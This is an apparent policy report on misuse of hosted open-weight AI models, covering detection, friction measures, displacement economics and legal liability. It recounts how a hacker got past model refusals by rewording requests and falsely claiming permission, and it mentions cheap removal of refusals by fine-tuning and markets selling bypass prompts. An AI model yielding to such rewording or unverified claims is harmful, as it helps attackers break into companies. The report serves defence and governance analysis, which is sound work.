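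Customers also have to trust that the company describes its service honestly. Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, while the customers thought a Kimi model was answering. If the allegation is right, those customers' prompts went to a company whose policies they had never agreed to, and their provider's promises about storage and monitoring would have given them little protection.

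### Warning other companies

When an operation uses several companies' models, one company's findings can help another recognise the part that used its own models. Anthropic shared its findings about the dating apps with the companies whose models had supplied pictures and suggested replies. It also published some internet domains and addresses, along with an outline of how the apps had got past app store reviews. It sent the publishers' identities directly to Apple and Google. This division makes sense because a public list helps small hosts that nobody thought to contact, while the app stores can act against a publisher.

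Most companies don't have such contacts. Rao and colleagues call the sharing of information about AI systems immature. Participants in the workshops weren't sure where to report a problem with a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Rao and colleagues also cite research on the lack of a central body to receive reports. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing them. Companies also have little incentive to publicise incidents that make them look bad.

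Hosts can avoid some of these problems by sharing only the domains an operation uses, the addresses of its relays, and a description of the pattern, such as a coding platform that sends only biology questions to one model. Another host rarely needs to see the prompts. Payment details and email addresses would make matching easier, but they identify people, so hosts need a legal basis and firm rules before exchanging them.

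When hosts share warnings, they can also spread mistakes. In the example with a million accounts, 50 of the 136 alerts left after the second check concerned innocent customers. If the provider passed on all 136, more than a third of the people it named would have done nothing wrong, and they might lose access to several services at once. Hosts should share only what an investigator has confirmed, say how confident they are, and withdraw a warning when an appeal succeeds. A host that receives a warning should investigate the account rather than close it on the warning alone.

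Small providers probably have the most to gain from sharing information, because a large developer's investigation may give them a lead they could not have found themselves. They also have information to offer. If people turn to open-weight models when closed ones refuse their requests, the hosts of the open-weight models may see the most dangerous part of an operation, while the companies that could recognise the rest of it see only harmless work.

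## How obstacles affect dangerous users, and where those users go

Finding abuse takes time, and people who lose one account can open another. Hosts can also make misuse harder before they have any reason to suspect a particular customer. Friction is an obstacle, such as an identity check, a delay or a usage limit, that makes misuse harder without making it impossible. Misuse may then take more money, time or effort, or carry a greater risk of getting caught. A prohibition takes the option away, for example when a host stops offering a model.

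For open-weight models, whether a ban is a prohibition or only friction depends on how many hosts adopt it. If one inference provider refuses to run an uncensored version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, nobody can get it there at any price, but a determined user can look for another provider, so the ban only adds friction.

A good obstacle hinders abusers far more than honest customers. An identity check, for example, may take a student ten minutes, while someone who can't give their real name has to buy a stolen identity.

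### The main kinds of obstacle

The simplest obstacle is a deposit. A host could require $50 in advance for each new account, which the customer can spend on the model but loses if the host closes the account for abuse. This hardly affects an honest business, but someone with thousands of accounts has to fund every one. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese laboratories used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At $50 each, the deposits would have totaled about $1.2 million. A deposit does little to stop someone who needs only one account, and it shuts out people who have no bank card or can't spare the money.

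Identity checks require documents such as a passport or a company's registration papers. They deter people who are afraid of being traced and make bans last longer, because a banned user can't easily return under the same name. They work less well against criminals who already have stolen documents. The host pays for each check and has to protect the data.

A check is also useful only if it establishes the right fact. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

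A host might make new customers wait three days for full access. This waiting period stops people in a hurry, including some who pay with a stolen card that its owner will soon report, but organised groups can open accounts weeks ahead. The delay is worst for defenders in an emergency, such as the Hugging Face staff who needed a model to analyse the break-in in July. A host can reduce this problem by exempting established customers and letting security teams register before they need help.

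Usage limits work best against abuse that takes a lot of computing. AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at a long simulated attack. If a host limited new accounts to 5 million tokens a day, an attempt that used all 100 million would take 20 days on one account, or a single day if it were split across 20 accounts. But a limit would do almost nothing to prevent a dangerous answer about biology, which may take only a few thousand tokens. Among honest customers, limits most hurt new companies whose product suddenly becomes popular.

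Filters on sensitive requests can be very weak obstacles when users can try again. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations. Each time, the hacker reworded the request less aggressively, repeated that he had permission to test the target, and got the help he wanted. Blocks would have hindered him more if each had also lowered his usage limit, or if the third had triggered an identity check. The host would then need a quick appeal process, because professional security testers would trigger the same filter.

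Fine-tuning services and uploaded derivatives deserve extra checks. Getting an uncensored model takes no skill, because Hugging Face stores thousands of them. Most people lack the hardware to run a large one, but a host that runs any uploaded file supplies it. The host could send each upload a set of dangerous requests and see whether it refuses. Answers to the 1,111 requests that Dombrowski and colleagues used would cost about $8, assuming 500 tokens per answer and Kimi K3's price of $15 per million output tokens.

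A derivative that fails this test may not have been built for misuse, since fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken refusals. The host could add its own filter or ask who the customer is and what the model is for. Customers with confidential models may object to the test, but the host can run it without seeing their prompts or training data.

### Trusted access

The Ethiopian hacker's claim to have permission took no effort to make because nobody checked it. Uren concludes that it is impossible to tell legitimate security work from crime without more context. With trusted access, a host gets that context outside the conversation by verifying a researcher once, and then allows them to make requests that it blocks for others.

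A security tester might apply for less restricted access with proof of employment and a contract showing which systems they may attack. A biologist might supply a project description and their institution's safety approval. After checking these with the employer or institution, the host would issue a separate key that works only for the approved kind of request and expires after, say, six months. With that key, the researcher could use either the model with a looser filter or an uncensored derivative.

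Developers already do something similar with their own models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Inference providers have less control, because a researcher they reject can download an open-weight model. But trusted access still lets providers filter everyone else's requests more strictly without taking a useful tool away from defenders.

Verified experts can also cause harm. The virologists in Anthropic's chikungunya case might have passed a check of their qualifications, and a criminal could steal a tester's key. Hosts should therefore keep more records of trusted customers' sensitive requests, though this will put off customers who want zero data retention.

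The scheme also favours people with well-known employers. An independent researcher, or a laboratory in a country where the host has no contacts, may have good reasons for a request but no easy way to prove them. Saxe objects in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that defenders lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model just as attackers gained a capable open-weight one. A programme for a few dozen large companies would do little to address that objection. Small security firms and hospital staff also need to be able to join, and to get a decision within days.

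### Whether abusers depend on hosts

The argument for friction at hosts has three premises:

1. Many would-be abusers lack the skill or hardware to run the largest models themselves, so they depend on hosts.
2. Hosts can raise the cost of misuse.
3. Higher costs prevent some harm.

The price of running a current frontier model is a good test of the first premise. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so Kimi K3's hosting costs are a fair guide to those of K3.1 Pro.

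Memory is the main difficulty. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 specialised parts, called experts, at a time, but the machine has to keep all of them in fast memory (快刀青衣, 2026, *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*). According to the hosting company Featherless, even the smallest published compressed version takes up 466 gigabytes, while the largest consumer graphics cards have 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 15 cards just to hold the model.

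The prices in the table come from 快刀青衣, from the cloud companies DigitalOcean and Hyperstack, and from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which also covers Kimi K3.

| Way to use Kimi K3 | Price |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | $3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output tokens |
| Renting eight AMD chips | About $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month |
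| Renting 32 older Nvidia chips | $64 an hour |
| Buying 64 chips, as Moonshot recommends | More than 17 million yuan (well over $2 million) |

The 64 chips would draw almost 45 kilowatts, far more than a household supply can provide. CometAPI, which sells access to hosted models, notes that 64 chips are recommended for efficient use and that the official minimum is eight top-end chips. Featherless puts the cost of buying hardware at $740,000, which most individuals can't afford.

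Renting machines considerably weakens the premise. Eight hours at $38 an hour cost about $300, which a ransomware gang can easily afford. Setting up the model takes less skill than one might expect. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, Hyperstack had the model running on 32 chips eleven minutes after starting the software. It then published a guide, which a coding agent could probably help a less skilled person follow. Someone who rents machines still depends on a compute provider, but the provider normally can't read the prompts.

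Many crimes also don't require the largest model. Saxe points out that GLM-5.2 runs on eight Nvidia H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere," and Uren thinks the Ethiopian hacker could now automate the same work with Qwen 3.6 on a private machine. But criminals who have a model may not use it well. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* quoted Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security as saying that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found wasn't very good, and that criminals' skills hadn't caught up with their ambitions.

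The first premise therefore holds for unskilled people who want the strongest models, but not for organised groups. It also gets weaker as small models improve.

### Whether hosts can raise the cost

Abusers can avoid a host's checks by using someone else's access. Axios reports that criminals already buy stolen keys, malicious models, and prompts for getting around refusals. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a marketplace, silver.inc, that resold access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. Its supply chain started with automated scans for poorly protected AI systems. Cohen and Fogel's company, Pillar Security, set up decoy systems that recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day.

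Stolen access can therefore be cheaper than an honest account. Stricter sign-up doesn't change that, so hosts also have to protect their customers' keys. They could set a default spending cap on every key and ask the customer to confirm any sudden increase, which would limit how much a thief can resell. Cohen and Fogel, whose company sells protection against such attacks, recommend similar limits because these attackers look for the easiest target.

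Unsecured private servers are another source of free access. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days. They ran Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine. Changing a single setting makes it reachable from the internet. Many of the servers appeared only briefly, but about 5,000 were both capable and online 87% of the time on average. The owner pays for the electricity an attacker uses, and no abuse team monitors the server.

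Not every server that a scan finds is usable. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) tested a sample of 384 and found that about 57% responded to requests to generate text. Which models the servers run matters more than how many respond. In SentinelLABS's data, the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, at least 200 times as many. Models of the smaller size are good enough to write spam and phishing messages, so obstacles at hosting companies will do little to prevent those. They are a poor substitute for anyone who needs a frontier model to attack a well-defended network.

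### Whether a higher cost prevents harm

Saxe believes that logging helped limit attackers' use of AI agents until this summer, because attackers who used closed models knew that the companies' logs could later expose their methods and targets. This is plausible, but it is one expert's judgement rather than a measurement, and logging clearly didn't deter the Ethiopian hacker.

Police operations against cybercrime are better evidence of what happens when a service becomes harder to get. In the same newsletter, Uren reviews Operation Endgame, an international campaign that has been taking down criminal services since 2024. The malware Bumblebee disappeared in May 2024 and was back by October. SystemBC returned within three months and DanaBot within six. When police closed some services, criminals moved to another called Rhadamanthys, until police took that down too.

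These cases show displacement, the move of a blocked user to another supplier, but the takedowns also made the criminals' work harder. According to the security company Proofpoint, whose analysis Uren cites, the criminals had to spend time rebuilding their methods, and some sellers became stricter about whom they would deal with. A deposit or an identity check at an AI host would probably have a smaller effect, because it only makes a service less convenient, whereas a takedown removes the whole service.

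After Civitai banned models of real people, users moved the equivalent of about 15% of those models to Hugging Face, which gives a rough figure for displacement. DNA synthesis is another common comparison, because some companies check orders for dangerous sequences. But the number of refused orders doesn't show how many people gave up and how many went to a company that doesn't check.

A host could measure the effect of friction by randomly assigning a three-day wait to half its new customers and comparing how much confirmed abuse came from each half. This would work well for spam but not for rare abuse. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, 100,000 accounts in each half would include only about ten malicious ones, and a fall from ten to five could easily be due to chance. The host would also need information from other hosts to learn where the missing abusers had gone.

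### Where blocked users go

Invented prices can illustrate displacement. Suppose an abuser can use a careful host for $100, use a lax host for $150, or rent machines for $3,000, and always chooses the cheapest option. If the careful host introduces an obstacle that takes the equivalent of $400 in money and effort to get past, the abuser will switch to the lax host, so the obstacle raises the cost of misuse by only $50. If both hosts introduce it, the cheapest option costs $500.

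An obstacle's effect on harm depends on how much people are willing to pay. In the table, 1,000 people want to misuse the model. Of these, 400 would pay up to $120, 300 up to $400, 200 up to $1,000 and 100 up to $5,000.

| Obstacle | Careful host | Lax host | Rented machines | Abusers who remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **$100** | $150 | $3,000 | 1,000 |
| $400 at the careful host | $500 | **$150** | $3,000 | 600 |
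| $400 at both hosts | **$500** | $550 | $3,000 | 300 |
| $4,000 at both hosts | $4,100 | $4,150 | **$3,000** | 100 |

The obstacle at one host makes 400 people give up but sends the other 600 to a host that may not be looking for abuse. If the careful host would have stopped half its abusers, 500 of the original 1,000 would have succeeded without the obstacle. With it, 600 succeed if the second host stops no one. An obstacle at a single host can therefore increase successful misuse if that host was good at detection. When both hosts add the obstacle, 300 people remain, all at the careful host, and only 150 succeed.

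Until other hosts also add obstacles, the careful host should therefore use ones that are hard to notice or that apply late, such as a lower usage limit after several suspicious requests. It should save its most burdensome obstacles for uses where it is unlikely to detect harm.

Because abusers can rent machines for $3,000 instead, raising the obstacle at both hosts above $2,900 adds nothing to their cost but still burdens honest customers. This limit is lower for abusers who share the machines. If 20 of them split the $3,000, each pays $150, the same as at the lax host. At DigitalOcean's real price, 200 people could share a month of Kimi K3 for $139 each.

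Saxe expects criminals to do this commercially and predicts a black market of inference providers. Such a service makes economic sense once it is busy. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* estimates that the most efficient machines can serve the model for about $0.08 per million tokens, input and output combined. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* puts the cost on another type of machine at $0.11 to $0.16, depending on the rent. Honest companies can also save money by running models themselves. *Thomson* (2026) reports that one organisation saved 19.7% on GLM-5.2 compared with outside inference providers.

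But an illegal host faces other problems. Its customers have to trust a criminal with their prompts and money, and it has to advertise without attracting the police. A compute provider might also notice that one renter's machines are serving hundreds of people. These problems probably keep black-market prices well above the cost of the hardware, though they don't make a black market impossible.

Coordination among legitimate hosts is difficult because dangerous users need to pay only what the cheapest host without checks charges. A router such as OpenRouter could require all its providers to test uploaded derivatives and limit new accounts, which would be quicker than persuading each provider separately. Developers could also add safety conditions to their licences. 快刀青衣 notes that Kimi K3's licence already sets extra terms for model services above a certain revenue or number of users, so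 Moonshot could include safety conditions in those terms. Hosts below that size would be exempt, and dishonest ones would ignore the licence.

National rules can also move users abroad. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, reports that the US government was considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If American hosts dropped those models, their customers could go to foreign hosts, some of which might check less for misuse. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Huawei has announced that its chips will run Kimi K3.1 Pro, so foreign hosts wouldn't necessarily need American hardware.

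### The case for putting the effort into defence

Uren calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle," because open-weight models keep improving, their safeguards are easy to remove, and ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models. Uren thinks governments should make government and company systems harder to break into, to prepare for a time when everyone has a model as good as Claude Mythos 5 on their desk. Saxe wants to help defenders adopt AI faster, because only its efficiency gains give them a real chance to catch up on neglected security work.

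On this view, friction does more harm than good if it slows defenders while attackers run their own models. The Hugging Face incident shows that this can happen, and it is a strong argument against broad filters that block all security work and checks so slow that small defenders give up.

It is a weaker argument against friction in general, because a temporary obstacle can still be useful. The smallest version of Kimi K3 needs about 15 times the memory of a large consumer graphics card. If the memory needed for the same ability halved every year, one of those cards could run an equally capable model in about four years, or in two if it halved every six months. Nobody knows the real rate, but a year or two is enough time to fix many flaws and replace some old systems. Stout writes that export controls at best provide time, and that their value depends on how a country uses it, which is also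 true of obstacles to misusing a model.

Convenience also matters, because many people who would misuse a model through a website won't rent machines, install special software or trust a criminal seller. Uren's own account of police takedowns supports this reply, since Uren thinks disrupting criminal services is worthwhile even though they return, and compares it to mowing a lawn. But obstacles at hosts will lose value over time in a way that takedowns may not, because police can take down a service again when it returns, while nobody can take back a model's weights.

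Some opponents of restrictions on open weights still support controls on access. Stout opposes restricting the weights but argues that companies providing access may be able to prevent misuse at the lowest cost, since they can see sign-ups, payments and patterns of use. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also points to cloud services, identity systems and monitoring as the places where AI systems interact with the outside world.

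Whether friction is worth the trouble probably depends on the harm. Small models are freely available and good enough for phishing and ordinary fraud, so the money is better spent on defence. Hosts should accept more friction to prevent help with biological weapons, because even a few dangerous users matter and vaccines and other defences take a long time to prepare.

### What the checks cost everyone else

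Identity checks create collections of personal data that thieves want. *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* (Geudens, 2026) gives the example of a November data theft in Belgium, in which an attacker took the details of about 1.2 million people in 82 municipalities from a company that provides services to recycling centres. An AI host with a million passport scans would be an even more attractive target. The host could instead have a specialised company check the documents, and itself keep only a confirmation that the customer passed. This reduces the number of places where the data can leak, but customers still have to trust the company that does the checking.

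Identification requirements also prevent people from asking sensitive questions anonymously. A journalist in a repressive country may have good reason not to give their name to a host, and a filter can't easily distinguish that reason from a criminal's. Hosts could let customers use ordinary models anonymously and require identification only for the strongest models or for particular dangerous subjects.

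Deposits and identity checks would burden users in poorer countries more. A $50 deposit is a much larger expense for many students there than for an American company. Some people lack a passport or an international bank card, and identity-checking software may not recognise the documents they do have. The policy site Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build frontier models, and many can't afford to depend on expensive closed ones. They can download open weights, but those without the hardware to run a large model need a host. Hosts could accept local forms of identification, and could let a university vouch for its students and cover their deposits.

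Another article on Just Security argues that export controls would force developers to check everyone who wants an open model, which would destroy open access and hold back innovation. That objection is strongest when the check applies to downloads. A check at an inference provider does less damage to openness because the weights stay available to anyone who can run them, but for the same reason it can't stop a well-equipped abuser.

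A checking system costs small hosts more per customer, because much of its cost doesn't depend on how many customers they have. If software, staff and legal advice cost $200,000 a year, a host with a million customers pays $0.20 for each, while one with 1,000 customers pays $200. Strict requirements could push small hosts out of the market and reduce the competition that keeps open-weight models cheap. Small hosts could spread the cost by sharing a verification service, and a host that serves only small models with little dangerous ability may not need one.

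## Who is responsible for misuse of a hosted model

Hosts can look for abuse and make it harder, but whether they must do so depends on how the law and the industry divide responsibility. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a capable model. Someone unconnected to the developer removes its refusals and uploads the modified version. An inference provider runs that version, and a customer uses it to write messages for a fake investment scheme that takes €400,000 from 80 people.

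### One fraud and four parties

Asking who is responsible for misuse may mean asking who caused the harm, who could have stopped it, or who is legally liable for it.

The customer caused the fraud by any standard. How much the others contributed depends on what would have happened without them. If the customer asked only for friendly, well-written messages about an investment, the original model would probably have written them too, so removing the refusals probably made no difference. If the customer asked openly for help deceiving pensioners, the original might have refused, but thousands of other uncensored models were available. That doesn't completely excuse the stranger who uploaded this one, since everyone who uploads such a model could say the same.

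Once a model has been downloaded, its developer has no control over the copies, but an inference provider has a good deal of control over the copy it runs. In the example, only the provider and the customer could have stopped the fraud halfway through. The developer could have acted only before release, and only by making the refusals harder to remove.

| Party | Part in causing the fraud | Control while it happens | Likely position in law |
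|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Built the model | None over downloaded copies | May have duties before release; unlikely to answer for the fraud |
| Modifier | Removed the refusals | Can delete the upload, but not copies | May have broken the licence; a crime usually requires intent to help |
| Inference provider | Ran the model | Can block requests or close the account | Few duties until it learns of the fraud |
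| Customer | Committed the fraud | Complete | Guilty of fraud |

The party with the best chance to intervene therefore has few legal duties until someone tells it about the misuse. Partnership on AI warns that when so many actors are involved, no one may take responsibility. It also recommends that rules distinguish deliberate misuse from recklessness. A provider that runs any uploaded file without testing it is reckless rather than malicious, so it makes more sense to regulate it like a careless manufacturer than like an accomplice.

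### European law

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on their providers, meaning whoever develops a model and places it on the European market. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. A provider must document the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers are exempt from the first two duties for models with public weights and a free, open licence.

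The Act doesn't exempt open models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with adversarial methods, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. For open-weight models, the testing should include a worst-case evaluation.

A modifier can also become a provider. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes far less. Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters in use at a time and D the number of tokens. With 100 billion parameters and the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attack, that comes to

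6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁸ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations.

For an original model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 18,000 times what the stranger in the example used. The stranger therefore has no duties as a provider. A threshold based on computing power suits companies that make a model more capable, but it doesn't cover people who need little computing power to make one less safe.

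A repository doesn't become the provider of models that other people upload, and an inference provider that only runs someone else's model normally doesn't either. Their duties come mostly from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. The DSA covers hosting services, which it defines as services that store information at a user's request. Repositories and cloud servers fit this definition well.

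Under the DSA, a host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it loses this protection if it learns of the content and fails to act quickly. It must let anyone report illegal content, and a report counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without detailed legal research. The host must also give reasons when it removes something, and inform the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Larger platforms have to suspend users who often upload clearly illegal material. But governments cannot impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what users store.

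If someone reports the stranger's upload, the repository doesn't have to remove it, because a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests is not illegal in itself. The law is less clear if a victim reports the fraud to the inference provider. The provider may be storing a modified model at the customer's request, which resembles hosting, but it also generates the messages on its own machines, which goes beyond storage. Until courts decide, a cautious provider should handle such a report as if the DSA's rules for hosts applied.

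Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that existing governance frameworks weren't equipped for the risks of open weights. Uncensored derivatives are still a good example, because the AI Act deals mainly with the original model and the DSA with illegal content, so usually neither covers the derivative.

### American law

The United States has no general law on hosting AI models. It imposes a few duties related to particular harms, and some states have laws written for developers.

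The strictest duty concerns child sexual abuse material. Online services, including companies that offer storage or processing to the public, must report apparent material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they actually know of it. That wording probably covers all three kinds of host. But the statute says they don't have to search for it, so a provider that never looks at its outputs will rarely have anything to report.

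Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The duty applies mainly to sites where users post content, so it may cover a repository but probably not an inference provider. Because it covers pictures rather than models, a victim could get a fake picture taken off a model's page, but apparently not the adapter that produced it.

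California goes further for websites that make such pictures. Since January 2026, its AB 621 has allowed lawsuits against companies that knowingly keep supplying services to a deepfake pornography site. The law presumes a supplier knows if it doesn't stop within 30 days of receiving evidence. It could apply to a compute provider that rents machines to the site.

The federal government has also considered identity checks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) presented the plan as a way to detect malicious foreign cyber activity. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still described the rule as a proposal in a version of its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* based on a March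 2025 copy. The department doesn't appear to have finalised it since.

The proposal would have left out much of the hosting business anyway. According to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), it covered services on which a customer can run software "that is not predefined." That includes compute providers but excludes inference providers whose customers only send prompts to a fixed list of models. A provider that lets customers upload modified models would be a borderline case.

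Three states have laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027 and that New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to a July 2026 client alert on the Illinois law.

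None of the three applies to a company merely because it hosts a model. Amazon, for example, could have duties for a model it developed itself, but not for another company's model that it runs on Bedrock. This also weakens the reporting rules for open-weight models, because developers have to report incidents, but hosts are more likely to see them and don't have to tell the developer.

Whether victims can sue a host depends partly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most civil claims over content that someone else provided. It probably protects a repository that stores a model uploaded by someone else, but it may not protect an inference provider that runs a model to generate fraudulent messages for a user, because a court could decide that the provider helped create them.

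### Where export controls can still act

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after weights are public, but only "at the right chokepoints." Published weights are a poor chokepoint. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a January 2025 American rule that created an export category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule left out published weights because, according to Tech Policy Press, nobody can contain their distribution. The government soon stopped enforcing the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule formally abolished the category on 19 November 2026.

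The chips that run a model are easier to control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control regime, as reasonably effective for physical, traceable goods. The November rule extends chip controls to rented computing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule should stop companies from getting around the limits by using data centres in third countries.

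Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster reports that the threshold for "significant" is 12 million in total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

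GLM-5.2 runs on eight H200s. A fraudster or small hacking group that rents that many uses about 1% of the rule's threshold. Coverage also depends on where a company has its headquarters, so the rule doesn't cover a criminal firm based in most other countries. The rule may slow Chinese laboratories that train or serve frontier models on a large scale, but it won't stop people from misusing models that are already public. Just Security adds that export controls on open models would do little about misuse inside the United States.

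Access to a hosted model is another possible point of control. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic treated remote use of a closed model as an export. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, existing rules may not support this. The rules don't count potential access to a technology as a release, and a comparable rule exempts the finished form of a program, as opposed to its human-readable source code. The government could respond that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. That argument is weak for an open-weight model, since anyone can download the original.

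Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. If the government wins, it could regulate many other services that foreigners use remotely, perhaps including inference providers. Those providers would then have to verify customers' nationality, even though the same customers could rent the same model abroad. Checking who customers are and what they are doing would probably prevent more misuse than checking their nationality.

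### Voluntary standards

Since the law asks little of hosts until they know about abuse, voluntary standards could fill some of the gap.

Partnership on AI lists 15 strategies for preventing, detecting and responding to harm from open models, and divides them among developers, modifiers, hosts and application makers. The strategies relevant to hosting include clear moderation rules for stored models, penalties for breaking those rules and ways to report incidents. The list also includes monitoring for misuse, but the workshop that produced it said the role of two of the four groups "merits exploration." The workshop set no minimum share of traffic for hosts to check.

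China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, responds partly to the worldwide spread of open-source models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists logging, watermarking and complaint channels among the framework's measures for systems in operation. Logs help a host investigate misuse, but a host can keep them without checking them for abuse. China's binding rules of 2023 are stricter on this point. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must act when they discover illegal use, keep records and report it.

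Companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance in July for a different purpose, to support continued access to open models (Kelley, 2026, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*). By early August it had more than 120 members (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*). The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* proposes an exchange called SAFE, which would collect reports of AI incidents and near misses in confidence, warn those affected and use repeated failures to develop shared safeguards.

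| Standard | What it asks for | Monitoring of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Moderation rules, enforcement, incident reporting | Suggested, without a minimum |
| China's framework 2.0 | Logging, watermarking, complaint channels | Logging, but not specifically by hosts of other companies' models |
| Open Secure AI Alliance's SAFE proposal | Confidential sharing of incidents and near misses | No |

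SAFE could give small hosts the warnings they now lack, but only after someone notices an incident. A host could take part in good faith, have nothing to report, and still be serving the fraudster in the example. An alliance with so many hosting and cloud companies could do more by agreeing on minimum standards, such as testing every uploaded derivative and answering abuse reports within a day.

### Why hosts monitor too little

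A host pays the full cost of monitoring, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose monitoring costs a host $300,000 a year, prevents $2 million in losses to fraud victims, and saves the host $50,000 in disputed payments. Society gains a net $1.75 million, but the host loses $250,000, so it has a financial reason not to monitor.

The law could change this by making the provider pay a share s of the losses it could have prevented. Monitoring then pays for itself when

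50,000 + 2,000,000 × s ≥ 300,000,

that is, when s is at least 12.5%. The provider doesn't have to bear the whole loss to have a good reason to act. In practice, courts would struggle to decide which losses a provider could have prevented, especially when the fraudster could have used another host.

Liability that depends on knowledge can instead discourage monitoring. Suppose the provider's monitoring also turns up signs of another $1 million in fraud that it can't confirm in time, and a court makes it pay $100,000 of that because it had a warning. A competitor that never looked would pay nothing. The DSA deals with part of this problem, because a host doesn't lose its protection just for investigating voluntarily, although what it finds can still count as knowledge. American law on child abuse material has a similar weakness, because providers must report material they know about but don't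 have to look for it.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by protecting hosts that investigate in good faith and act within a reasonable time, and by treating hosts that deliberately ignore obvious warnings as if they knew about the misuse. For example, a host shouldn't be able to reduce its liability by leaving 50 complaints about one customer unread.

Some hosts have another reason to monitor, which is their reputation, because large business customers don't want a supplier known for hosting fraud. Reputation has less effect on a small provider that competes on price and privacy, because a promise not to look at prompts may attract more customers than a good abuse team would.

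### Whether hosts should have a legal duty

Supporters of a legal duty can point to this mismatch between costs and benefits. A duty would also stop careful hosts from losing customers to careless ones, at least within one country. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harm. It uses the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as a template because the directive treats software as a product.

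The directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, would not help the 80 victims in the example because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. It also exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity, which would usually protect the stranger who uploaded the derivative. A liability rule for hosts would have to cover fraud explicitly.

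Others would put the duty on developers. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Making developers responsible makes sense for worst-case testing and release decisions, because they have the most control before release. But it does little to stop a customer who commits fraud a year later with a derivative the developer has never seen.

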